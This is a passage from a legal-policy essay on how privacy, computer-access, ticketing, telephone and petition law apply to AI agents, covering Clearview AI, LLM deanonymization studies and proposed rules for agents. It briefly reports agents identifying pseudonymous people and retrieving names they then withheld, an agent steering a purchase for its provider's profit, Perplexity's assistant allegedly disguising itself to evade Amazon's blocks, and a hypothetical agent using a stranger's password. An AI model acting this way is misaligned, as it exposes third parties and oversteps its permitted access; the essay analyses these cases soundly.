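The best-known private compilation was made by Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Its software converts measurements of each face into a string of numbers called a faceprint. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives similar faces with links to the pages they came from, which often give a name. Nobody could have searched these billions of publicly viewable photographs by hand to find one stranger.

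Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that the First Amendment protected its right to collect and analyse them. The ACLU sued under the consent rule in Illinois's biometric privacy law, and in 2021 a state judge in Chicago let the lawsuit go ahead. She accepted that making faceprints had some constitutional protection but held that the state could still require consent. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals across the United States and not to sell access to police in Illinois for five years. Police elsewhere could remain customers.

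A federal judge approved a separate nationwide settlement in March 2025. Clearview had little cash, so it gave the people whose faces it had collected a 23 per cent stake, then worth about $52 million. Attorneys general from more than 20 states had objected, partly because the deal did not require Clearview to change what it does. The settlement also gives the victims a financial interest in the company's success.

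European regulators fined Clearview under the GDPR, which covers personal information even if it is public. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority announced a fine of €30.5 million in 2024. The French regulator said that people who post a photograph do not reasonably expect a face-recognition company to use it. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, which makes the fines hard to collect. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage.

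The British regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, reasoning that the regulator lacked jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company whose database helps its customers monitor people in Britain, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

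The Illinois rule applies when a company makes a faceprint, whereas the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for collecting the photographs at all. An AI agent that compiles deeds, lawsuits and forum posts doesn't need to make faceprints, so the Illinois statute would not apply to it, but the GDPR could.

### What agents can find out

Many people who post online under a pseudonym assume that nobody will take the trouble to identify them. Researchers measure how well software can identify such people by its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of the people it should have identified that it did identify.

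*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names and links, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 people, named 25 wrongly and mostly gave no answer for the rest.

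In their second experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model first extracted clues such as jobs, places and interests. Software then picked out the 100 accounts whose summaries were most similar to each profile, one model chose the most likely match, and a stronger model checked it and rated its confidence. By accepting only the matches rated most confidently, they found 45.1 per cent of the people at 99 per cent precision. An older technique without language models found 0.1 per cent.

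Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The models used the clues a skilled investigator would notice, but made the investigation far cheaper. Stevens thought few people would carry out such a "diligent search".

Other studies started from different data. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and employers of 30 consenting researchers and asked it to profile them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) covers agents that tried to identify people from records of their movements. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tested search data that Google must share with competitors under EU law. They built profiles of people who had attended public events and looked for those people's searches in an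 anonymised sample.

| Task | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name 338 forum users from their posts | 67% named, at 90% precision | $1 to $4 per person |
| Profile 30 researchers (using GPT-4o) | About 70 facts each, 92% of them correct | About 5 minutes per person |
| Identify people from their movements | 72% of the cases where the data allowed a clear answer | 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt |
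| Find 98,501 people in anonymised searches | 0.094% found | About 3 hours and €105 per confirmed match |

The high success rates come from people who were fairly easy to find. The forum users had openly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links, and academics leave many traces online. People who post more are also easier to match. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them, recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 3.1 per cent for people who mentioned one film in both profiles to 48.1 per cent for those who mentioned ten or more.

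The search-data experiment suggests that careful anonymisation can work. The attack's success rate, 0.094 per cent, was below the level that d'Entremont and colleagues had set in advance as an insignificant risk. But that is still about 93 people, and they considered €105 too little to deter an attacker. They also note that the EU's anonymisation rules protect only the people who make searches. Someone who looks up a neighbour by name may reveal the neighbour's information instead of their own.

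An agent's profile of a person can also contain errors. At 92 per cent accuracy, five or six statements in a profile of 70 are false. Human experts who did the same task for Chen and colleagues found only about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, but every one was correct. Someone who reads an agent's profile of a neighbour cannot easily tell which statements are false, and some may describe another person with the same name.

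Providers could tell their agents not to identify people, but the agents may still collect the information. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public information, and the best models identified the person in about 48 per cent of them. In one test, instructions to protect privacy reduced the success rate from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it. A rule that covers only what an agent tells its user would not cover this retrieval, and the name might remain in the provider's logs.

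Agents can also return to old data. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches under pseudonyms, and journalists soon identified one of the users. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes giving 40 of those search histories to an agent that could use the web. In one case, clues that identified nobody separately were together enough to narrow the candidates to one person. Once a history has a name attached, searches about illness or debt become part of that person's biography.

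### The same tools in a newsroom

Limits on bulk collection could also stop work that the public needs. In its brief in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the ACLU describes how ProPublica and the Texas Tribune obtained hundreds of hours of poorly labelled recordings from the investigation of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde. The reporters used a language model to help interpret them, and their account of the failed police response was a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize. Researchers who study large platforms also need tools that can read thousands of pages, because discrimination in housing advertisements, for example, is rarely visible on a single page.

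Companies have threatened legal action or sued over this kind of research. Meta threatened researchers at New York University whose volunteers had shared the political ads they saw on Facebook. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over scraping. In a survey of 167 researchers cited by the ACLU, respondents said they had cancelled, delayed or redirected more than 100 studies of X, and many feared a lawsuit.

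A rule against compiling files on private people would protect individuals and not platforms, but it could also block some research and journalism. The researchers in *Sandvig* wanted to know how websites behave, yet two of them planned to collect the profiles of real job-seekers to compare how a hiring website ranked people of different races. *Public by Default* (2018) scraped payments that Venmo users had left visible and reconstructed the daily routines of particular people to show how much the app revealed. The journalists who lost *Reporters Committee* were investigating possible corruption. Reporters often have to compile information about named people to find out whether a landlord, an official or a contractor has broken the law.

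Clearview's free-speech argument resembles the journalists' because it too collects and analyses public material. The ACLU has opposed Clearview and supported the researchers. These positions are consistent because its Illinois lawsuit objected to measuring faces without consent, not to copying photographs. That distinction works well for faces, but compiling a written profile involves no step comparable to measuring a face, so it is hard to say when reading becomes something that requires consent.

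How the collector uses the material may be a better guide. A researcher can publish statistics and delete the names, whereas Clearview keeps an index that customers can use to look up anyone. The Knight Institute, which joined the brief, has proposed that Congress protect public-interest research that preserves privacy. This would have helped the *Sandvig* professors, but not a reporter whose story is about one person. The GDPR instead requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism, so their courts have to decide who counts as a journalist.

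### The neighbour's records

Suppose a user in the United States is arguing with a neighbour about a fence and asks an agent for the deed to the neighbour's house. The agent reads that one document on a public website. It is hard to dispute that the agent should inherit the user's permission to do this. Nobody learns more than a visitor to the county office would, and making the user go in person would barely benefit the neighbour.

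Suppose the user instead asks for everything the agent can find. The agent collects the deed, a mortgage, a lawsuit and two building permits. It then works out that the neighbour writes on a health forum under a pseudonym, and adds an illness mentioned there to the file. The website cases support the user as long as the agent stays on open pages, and *Reporters Committee* doesn't bind private people. A claim for intrusion upon seclusion would probably fail for the official records, since Judge Fuld's opinion in *Nader* excludes facts available through normal inquiry. The neighbour has a stronger complaint about the forum. The posts were public, but the neighbour had taken the precaution of using a pseudonym, which would have defeated almost any ordinary inquiry, and the agent identified the neighbour anyway.

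The user's purpose can change which rules apply. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, companies that regularly assemble information about people for lenders, employers or landlords must take reasonable steps to ensure its accuracy and let people dispute mistakes, even if the information comes from public court files. If the user were a landlord deciding whether to accept the neighbour as a tenant, the agent's provider might have to comply. Congress chose to regulate compiling public facts for such decisions, but did not extend those rules to compiling them out of curiosity.

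In the third version, the user gives the agent a standing instruction to report anything new that appears about a neighbour. Each check only reads a public page, but the neighbour is now in a similar position to the LinkedIn members who chose "Do Not Broadcast". Those members accepted that anyone who looked would see a change, but they didn't want their contacts alerted to it. Someone who files for divorce can usually assume that the neighbours won't check the court's website that day. Permanently watching one person is also close to the monitoring that worried Judge Breitel in *Nader*. If the user meant to harass or intimidate the neighbour, stalking laws could apply as well.

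Some standing instructions are easy to defend. A tenant may want to know at once if a bank starts to foreclose on the building, and many American states run systems that notify crime victims when an offender leaves custody. Unlike an instruction to report "anything new," these alerts each cover one kind of event and go to someone with a particular reason to know.

To follow a standing instruction, an agent must also remember which records it has seen, so that it can tell which are new. If a court later seals the neighbour's file, the clerk will stop showing it to visitors, but the agent may still have a copy. The agent could avoid keeping one by storing only the case numbers and reading the live record each time.

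## Does a lawful act stay lawful when software repeats it thousands of times?

Besides observing, AI agents send requests to other people's computers, buy things, make phone calls and file documents. Anyone may search an auction site, buy a concert ticket, phone a stranger or comment on a proposed regulation, but American law already restricts some of these acts when people do them with software or in bulk.

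### A hundred thousand searches a day

In 1999 Bidder's Edge ran a website that let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69 per cent of the items came from eBay. To keep its copy of the listings up to date, Bidder's Edge used a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, and sent eBay 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day. eBay said these made up as much as 1.53 per cent of the requests it received, while Bidder's Edge said no more than 1.11 per cent. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other computers.

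eBay sued for trespass to chattels, the wrong of interfering with someone's movable property, in this case its servers. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), Judge Ronald Whyte granted a preliminary injunction. Bidder's Edge pointed out that the site was open to the public. Whyte answered that even if its crawlers had permission to make individual searches, they exceeded it "when they began acting like robots by making repeated queries". The injunction covered only automated searching, so employees of Bidder's Edge could still have copied the same listings by hand.

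The evidence of harm was weak, since eBay could not point to any lost sales or disruption. eBay compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's shop every day. Whyte replied that these robots would be invisible, get in nobody's way and make up less than 2% of customers. But the risk of imitation persuaded him. If Bidder's Edge could crawl the site freely, other companies would do the same, and together they might slow or crash eBay's computers.

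In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California limited this kind of trespass claim. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 employee addresses, criticizing how the company treated its staff. He continued after Intel told him to stop. The court ruled for Hamidi, by four votes to three according to Internet Library, because Intel's computers had worked as intended. This kind of trespass requires measurable harm to the system or a real threat of it. The time employees spent reading the emails and technicians spent trying to block them did not count as such harm.

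The state court's view of *eBay* carries weight because *eBay* applied California law. Whyte had written that no one has a legal right to use even a small part of another company's computer capacity. The California court considered that wrong as a general statement and instead explained the decision by the threat that others would imitate the defendant. Severson & Werson describe a later claim that failed under the same rule. The defendants had allegedly copied private legal and medical files without permission, but the claim failed because the files and the computers still worked.

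An agent that checks the price of boots once a minute makes 1,440 requests a day, which no large shop would notice. If a million users give their agents the same instruction, the shop receives 1.44 billion requests a day. The argument that imitators could together overload a server is therefore much stronger against AI agents than it was in Intel v. Hamidi. But it is hard to apply because no single user does measurable harm and each one is a customer the shop has invited. The shop would have a better claim against a provider that sends all the requests from its own servers.

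The failed negotiations between eBay and Bidder's Edge suggest a possible dividing line. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search only when one of its users asked, but Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl constantly. An agent that searches when its user asks is close to what eBay was willing to accept, while one with a standing instruction to watch a price is closer to the constant crawling it refused.

### Six tickets each

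Unlike server capacity, the number of seats in a concert hall is fixed. The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) makes it unlawful to bypass a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or order of purchase. It also forbids reselling tickets bought this way if the reseller knew or should have known. Its stated purpose is "equitable consumer access", and it applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

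The main provision of the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act does not mention bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*, ticket brokers relied on the Act's name to argue that it did not apply to them because they used no bots. A judge in the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case in April 2026 because the Act applies to "any person". He reasoned that people working together can do the same damage as a bot. The brokers also argued that Ticketmaster tolerated what they did, but the judge held that the Act applies however strictly a seller enforces its limits.

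The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that brought the case, alleges that the brokers obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and used 49 of them to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per customer. That averages fewer than six tickets per account, so most of the purchases may have looked proper individually. Someone can see the violation only by noticing that the same buyers controlled all the accounts.

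The government has enforced the Act unevenly. The Justice Department and the FTC announced the first cases in 2021, more than four years after the Act passed. In October 2026 the department sued a San Diego broker that had allegedly bought 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,000 events (Alston, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*, 2026). Fines can reach $53,000 per violation (WSOC TV, *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes*, 2026).

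An AI agent that buys two tickets for a fan could break the Act if it defeats a test meant to keep software out of the queue, even though Congress was not worried about purchases like this. The Act prohibits getting around the control, however few tickets the agent buys. If the seller admits agents and the fan stays within the ticket limit, the Act allows the fan to use one.

### A voice on the telephone

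A person may generally phone a stranger and speak to them, although telemarketers must respect do-not-call lists. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is stricter about machines. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes the Act's ban on calling a home with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented or an exception applies. A similar rule for mobile phones also covers automatic dialling equipment. Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright to Hold Written Consent* (2026) describes the Act's target as invasive telemarketing. Recorded messages made such calls cheap because companies no longer had to pay someone to make each one.

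In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Cooley notes that the ruling came soon after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that AI voices in automated calls remain legal under the same restrictions as recordings, although headlines called them illegal. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even if a live person controls the voice so that it seems to be their own.

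The rule on voices applies even to a single call. Its wording covers an agent that rings a plumber's mobile once, in a synthetic voice, to ask about a leaking tap, though a plumber who advertises the number has arguably consented to such calls. The user could make the same call themselves without consent. The recipient can claim $500 for each unlawful call, so a thousand such calls could cost $500,000.

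Courts may not follow the FCC's ruling. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* describes a February 2026 decision that spoken consent is enough for telemarketing calls, although the FCC's rules require written consent. A 2025 Supreme Court decision left judges free to interpret the Act for themselves. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) predicts more disputes over who "makes" or "initiates" a call. When an agent places the call, that could be the user, who asked for it, or the provider, whose software chose the number and the words. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raised a similar question about access to a website.

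The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, an August 2024 proposal, also asked for comments on making AI callers identify themselves and on protecting beneficial uses. For example, someone who cannot speak may need a synthetic voice to make any call.

### Papers that somebody has to read

Anyone may comment on a proposed federal regulation, and the agency must consider the relevant points. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, most of them in the names of real people who had not agreed. Another 9.3 million opposed repeal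 under invented names, and one college student submitted 7.7 million of these with automated software.

Three companies that had supplied names for the industry's campaign and for others paid more than $4.4 million in penalties for inventing people's consent. No rule limited how many comments a campaign could submit, and advocacy groups may still collect a million identical letters from supporters who agree with them. Agencies are not supposed to count comments as votes, but the number still mattered because officials had to search the comments for arguments and both sides used the totals to claim public support.

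In Georgia, any voter may challenge the registration of another voter in the same county, for instance because a neighbour has moved away. Programs such as EagleAI compare the electoral roll with other records, flag possible mismatches and help fill in the forms. A 2021 state law made clear that one person may file an unlimited number of challenges. By mid-2023 people had filed nearly 100,000, and the news organisation ProPublica traced about 89,000 of them to six people. Officials must review each challenge, and voters may have to defend their registration because their records were wrongly matched with somebody else's.

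Georgia chose to let the permission cover bulk use, but federal law limits what officials may do with the results. In the 90 days before a federal election, states may not systematically remove people from the voter roll, although they may still remove people based on individual information. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama explained that mistakes are most dangerous in this period because eligible voters may not have time to correct them. In 2018, a federal judge in North Carolina applied the rule to counties that had removed voters after a few private people challenged thousands of them. The rule does not stop the challengers from filing more challenges.

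AI models have since made it easy to write documents that once took real thought. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. Some people had been submitting large numbers of applications, some of which AI may have written, and one person had sent more than 40 in a single round. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said they would stop paying for reports of security flaws. Volunteers had been spending too much time on AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

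Courts have a similar problem with precedents invented by AI. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions dealing with such errors, many involving people without lawyers. AI can generate a false citation in seconds, but the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff may spend an hour confirming that the case does not exist. These decisions reflect careless filing more than excessive volume, since a court would object to a single invented case.

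### Which harms depend on volume

These rules respond to four kinds of harm, and only some of them grow with the number of acts.

| Harm | Example | Can one act cause it? | Is volume enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using up a shared resource | Crawling eBay | Hardly ever | Yes, once it strains the system |
| Crowding out other people | Buying hundreds of concert tickets | Only if it takes the last place | Only if the supply is limited |
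| Deceiving the recipient about human involvement | A synthetic voice that passes for a person | Yes | No |
| Defeating a limit that only human effort supplied | Challenging thousands of voters | No | No, because the limit must also have been worth keeping |

The clearest case is when repetition uses up a shared resource. A server or a clerk's office can handle only so many requests, whether or not they are honest. But *Hamidi* shows how narrowly courts have protected this interest. Trespass to chattels protects computers but not the people who read what arrives on them, so it doesn't cover a city inspector's time, even though that is also limited.

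Deception depends very little on volume, since a single call in a cloned voice deceives the person who answers it. An agent can avoid deceiving people by disclosing what it is, even if it sends a million messages. Disclosure would not have helped eBay, which already knew that the crawler was a machine.

The argument about effort is the hardest to assess. Effort limited how often people used many permissions, so legislators never had to set a numerical limit. Stevens made a similar point about scattered criminal records, and Alito made it about the cost of following a car. But some of these limits protected nothing valuable. Discouraging applications is no reason to keep a badly designed benefits form. Anyone who wants to preserve such a limit has to show what it protected. For example, the effort of challenging a voter mostly protected voters from challenges by people who knew nothing about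 them.

Recipients also learned something from the effort a letter took. An official who received a two-page letter about a bus route could assume that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. An agent can write that letter in seconds, however little the person it acts for cares about the route. If officials respond by giving every letter less weight, people who write their own will lose influence too.

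### Rights that exist to be used

Lawmakers gave people the rights to comment, complain, appeal and sue because they wanted people to use them. Low use often shows that a process is too difficult. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received too little legal help, or none, with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who uses an agent to answer an eviction notice adds to the court's workload, but no more than a tenant with a lawyer would have by responding. If the courts could cope only because most poor tenants never responded, they already lacked the capacity to hear these cases before tenants used agents.

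The Supreme Court faced a similar dispute in *In re McDonald* (1989), when it stopped Jessie McDonald, who had made 73 earlier filings, from seeking certain rare orders without paying the usual fee. The majority reasoned that every document, however repetitive, takes up some of a court's limited resources. Justice Brennan, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the Court was oddly eager to police poor people's filings, and that doing so might take more work than denying them. The order still let McDonald file the same requests if he paid. Fees are therefore a weak way to control volume, because a fee that deters a poor tenant may not deter a company whose agent files ten thousand claims.

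The reply is much stronger when many people each use a right once than when one person uses it thousands of times. Ten thousand tenants who each file one answer give a court as much paperwork as one landlord who files ten thousand claims, but they deserve its attention much more. Limits per person, such as the cap on research applications or a six-ticket rule, allow for this difference. In Illinois, someone who makes seven public records requests in a week, or 50 in a year, may similarly have to wait longer for an answer, but the state does not count requests that journalists, academic organisations and non-profit groups make for their usual public purposes.

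Limits per person work only if the recipient can tell who is asking, as the 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts show. Checking identities has a drawback, because people who report a violent landlord or a corrupt official may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Limits per person also don't help an office that receives one honest request from each of a million people. It would have to hire more staff, use software to read requests that other software wrote, or decide which requests to answer first.

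## Which rule should decide what an agent may do?

American law has no single rule for what an AI agent may do. It has separate rules for houses, conversations, computers and public records, and lawmakers wrote most of them before agents existed. Scholars and judges have suggested several more general rules, but most had only one field in mind, such as hacking or police searches. Applying their ideas to all four assignments therefore extends some of those ideas further than the people who proposed them have.

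### The agent as the user's tool

Full inheritance treats the agent as the user's tool. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* defends a version in which the user is responsible for whatever a model says or does as an extension of them, including crimes it commits on their behalf. The exception is an agent that wildly exceeds its task. A user who asks for a flight is responsible if the agent uses a booking site, but may not be if it kidnaps an airline boss's son to get the tickets. Courts would settle the cases in between with agency law, which has long dealt with employees who mix work and personal errands, such as buying packing tape and a lottery ticket on the same trip.

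This rule's results are easy to predict, and courts don't have to decide when software stops being a tool. Capability would be a hard test to apply, because a trading program that makes millions of dollars in a day isn't obviously more or less capable than a chatbot that writes a poem about thermodynamics. Drivers also remain responsible for a cruise control system they don't understand.

Letting websites decide which tools people may use could also affect much simpler software than AI agents. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) notes that in 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of a browser that changed how people experienced its site. EFF argues that if websites could forbid such tools, they could also forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use.

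But being responsible for a tool doesn't make every use of it lawful, as the police found with the thermal imager in *Kyllo*.

### Whose errand is it?

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes a more limited rule for the CFAA. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to inherit the user's authorization to enter a website. The site operator could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own objectives. It would no longer matter whether the browser ran on the user's laptop or the provider's servers.

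Wu builds on the work of Orin Kerr, the law professor who criticized the mosaic theory. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr explains his test for shared passwords, which is that the borrower has the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's agent. He once gave his assistant the password to an email account to collect his students' assignments, and for that purpose her access legally counted as his. By contrast, he cites an employee who had a key to his employer's house to feed the pets, and who trespassed when he later let himself in for another reason.

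Wu turns this test into a presumption because the CFAA is a criminal statute and people need fair notice of what it forbids. Users can't see which machine runs the software and may not know whether the site has objected to it. Wu would apply the presumption to Perplexity even though its Assistant allegedly disguised itself, because the customer's password was still valid and Amazon was blocking only the customer's choice of software. Shops could still block agents, close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

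It is hard to separate the user's ends from the provider's, because a site operator never sees what the user asked for. Wu replies that the operator can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest through litigation. But one purchase can serve both the user and the provider. Riedl and Desai's agent carried out the user's request, but it chose the $450 item because its provider had a deal with the seller and would earn money from the sale. Calling that hacking seems wrong, since the shop made a sale, yet the provider plainly had its own objective.

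The presumption also does little to protect a user's neighbour. An agent that compiles a file on the neighbour at the user's request is still doing what its user asked. Wu was writing about companies that run websites, which can block an agent or enforce a contract, but a neighbour usually can't do either.

### Asking the outsider

If agents needed separate permission, the user's consent would never be enough. Judge Chesney applied this rule when she ruled for Amazon in March 2026, relying on *Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit vacated her order, but some state laws impose similar requirements. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before it is recorded, and Illinois requires companies to get a person's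 consent before making a faceprint of them.

The outsider has a fair claim to be asked, because the shop or the colleague bears some of the risk and never chose the provider. Asking is also practical when there are few people to ask. Wu describes how Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, lets agents find products and pay through its systems. Wu also notes that OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have published a standard for selling through agents. Wu offers these examples as reasons to leave the matter to contract, but they also suggest that many shops would agree if asked.

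The danger is that companies will refuse access for reasons unrelated to safety. EFF points out that businesses have used the CFAA against price-comparison tools for decades. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature buys products from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers, and Wu cites a report that some brands were upset to find their products included without their permission.

Kerr has a narrower doubt about whether accounts at many shops create a closed space. In earlier cases the password protected something private, such as personal messages or a police database, but many shops use accounts mainly to track customers or target advertisements. If those accounts don't create a closed space, the shops have a weaker claim to decide which software may enter.

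Requiring separate permission for agents works worst on the street, where nobody could ask every passer-by. Regulators would have to ban the camera or accept something much weaker than consent, like the small white light that shows Meta's glasses are recording.

### Restoring an earlier balance

Kerr (2011) also argues, in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, that when technology shifts the balance of power between police and suspects, the Supreme Court changes the rules to restore it. The Court tends to tighten the limits on the police when a new device makes evidence much easier to get, and to loosen them when a new device helps criminals. On this account, the police need a warrant to use a thermal imager on a home because the device gave them new power over homes, and they can search a car without a warrant because cars gave suspects a new way to escape.

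Kerr illustrates the changes by imagining a "Year Zero" in which nobody has any tools. The police can watch people in public, question witnesses, search by hand and make arrests. Each later invention disturbs that balance, and courts respond. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* describes a later book in which Kerr applies the theory to digital evidence, and notes that justices with opposed philosophies have agreed on this approach.

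The theory doesn't fit every case. Slobogin (2012) objects that a Court trying to restore the old balance would not have suggested in *Kyllo* that police may look into homes with any device in general public use. Those devices would include binoculars and perhaps telescopes, which show officers things nobody could have seen in colonial times.

If the theory were applied to agents, courts or legislators would ask how much people could do with a permission when they had to use it themselves. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) explains why statutes often don't contain the answer. Searching paper court files for private details took so much work that lawmakers had no reason to forbid it. Surden calls this kind of obstacle a "latent structural constraint", which protected people much as a legal right would have until technology removed it.

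The absence of a law therefore doesn't show that society chose to leave people unprotected. This is a strong reply to the argument that an agent may do anything no statute forbids. One of Surden's examples has since come true. In 2007, it was too expensive to look for disease risks by sequencing a stranger's DNA without permission, but sequencing is now cheap.

Surden doesn't want to preserve every old difficulty. The difficulty of searching stopped useful research as well as snooping, so a law that replaces that barrier can be narrower. For example, a state could restrict files on private individuals but still allow searches for a dangerous landlord's record.

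The theory has two weaknesses when applied to agents. First, Kerr thinks courts should usually wait until a technology and its uses are stable, because early rules are likely to be wrong, but AI models change so quickly that the wait might never end. Kerr does also allow for temporary rules, and a legislature could write an expiry date into a statute. Second, the baseline is hard to choose. Courts can consult a long history between the police and suspects, but nobody ever worked out the proper balance between a resident and the people who walk past the window.

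### Whether the information fits the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum treats privacy as the flow of information in ways appropriate to the setting in which people share it. Under her theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, it fits the setting for the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

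This theory can explain what is wrong with exposing the neighbour's forum posts, while a test that sorts facts into public and private cannot. Anyone could read the posts, but the neighbour wrote them under a pseudonym for other people with the same illness. The agent attaches the neighbour's name and gives the information to the other side in a dispute over a fence. The deed to the house doesn't raise this problem, because property records exist partly so that neighbours can settle boundaries. Under the theory, the agent's provider also counts as a new recipient, which is easy to overlook when the user was always free to see the information.

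Nissenbaum's theory gives less guidance where customs are changing. If most offices get used to AI note-takers, recording may become the norm at meetings, and speakers would lose protection because other people bought a product. The "general public use" element in *Kyllo* has the same defect. Nissenbaum would judge a new practice partly by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. That helps with a doctor's surgery, whose purpose is fairly clear, but a manager and a junior employee may disagree completely about the purpose of a staff meeting, and a criminal statute would need a clearer standard. The theory is also little help with harm caused by the volume of requests, since an agent that checks the price of boots every minute receives only what the shop wants customers to see.

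### The duties of a person

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, roughly as broad as people's duties. Designers would have to build agents that refuse to break the law for their users, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Agents could have these duties without having rights. The paper's main concern is government officials, whom legal immunities often protect from lawsuits. An agent built only for loyalty would carry out unlawful orders that some human employees would refuse.

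The proposal to give agents legal duties of their own would close the gap that the CFAA may leave when an agent logs in with a stranger's password on its own initiative. The agent would break the law by logging in, and a properly designed agent would not do it.

A simpler way to judge an agent is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Fictive Approach" and sees its appeal because it requires no new legal category. But the comparison may fail because agents might soon do things no human can, such as read dozens of books a day with perfect recall, copy themselves, or deal with hundreds of people at once. Judges would then have to decide whether such an act would be lawful if a human performed it. O'Keefe prefers giving agents actual legal duties, partly because legislators could then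 write some specifically for them.

The windowsill example shows how serious this problem is. No American statute forbids a person to remember every car that passed the house last month, because nobody can do it. A court that considered only human duties would therefore let the agent keep its log, just as it would under full inheritance. Placing duties directly on agents would avoid the comparison with humans, but somebody would still have to decide what those duties should be.

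### What an agent could do and what it did

Whichever rule they adopt, courts must also decide whether to judge an agent by what it can do or by what it does. Courts have taken both approaches. Judges considered conduct in *Graham* and *Dow Chemical*, but in *Ambriz* and *Chatrie* they considered what Google or the police could do with the data.

An ability test protects people who can't inspect a company's servers, but it gives the company little reason for restraint. A conduct test rewards restraint and lets people use powerful equipment for modest jobs, but outsiders often can't prove what an agent did.

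A test based on what an agent can do is harder for courts to apply to general-purpose agents. The model that orders boots could also compile a file on a neighbour, so nearly every errand would be suspect under such a test.

A better rule would consider what a particular agent can do with the access and records it has. An agent with a year of searchable footage can do much more harm to the people across the street than one with a single shop password and no stored history, even if its user has never asked it about anyone. This is close to what the judges did, since Kagan was concerned with the contents of Google's database rather than the sophistication of its software. Such a rule would also let users and providers reduce their risk by deleting footage or withholding passwords. Baker McKenzie reports that American cybersecurity agencies already recommend giving agents no more access than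 they need, although their aim is security.

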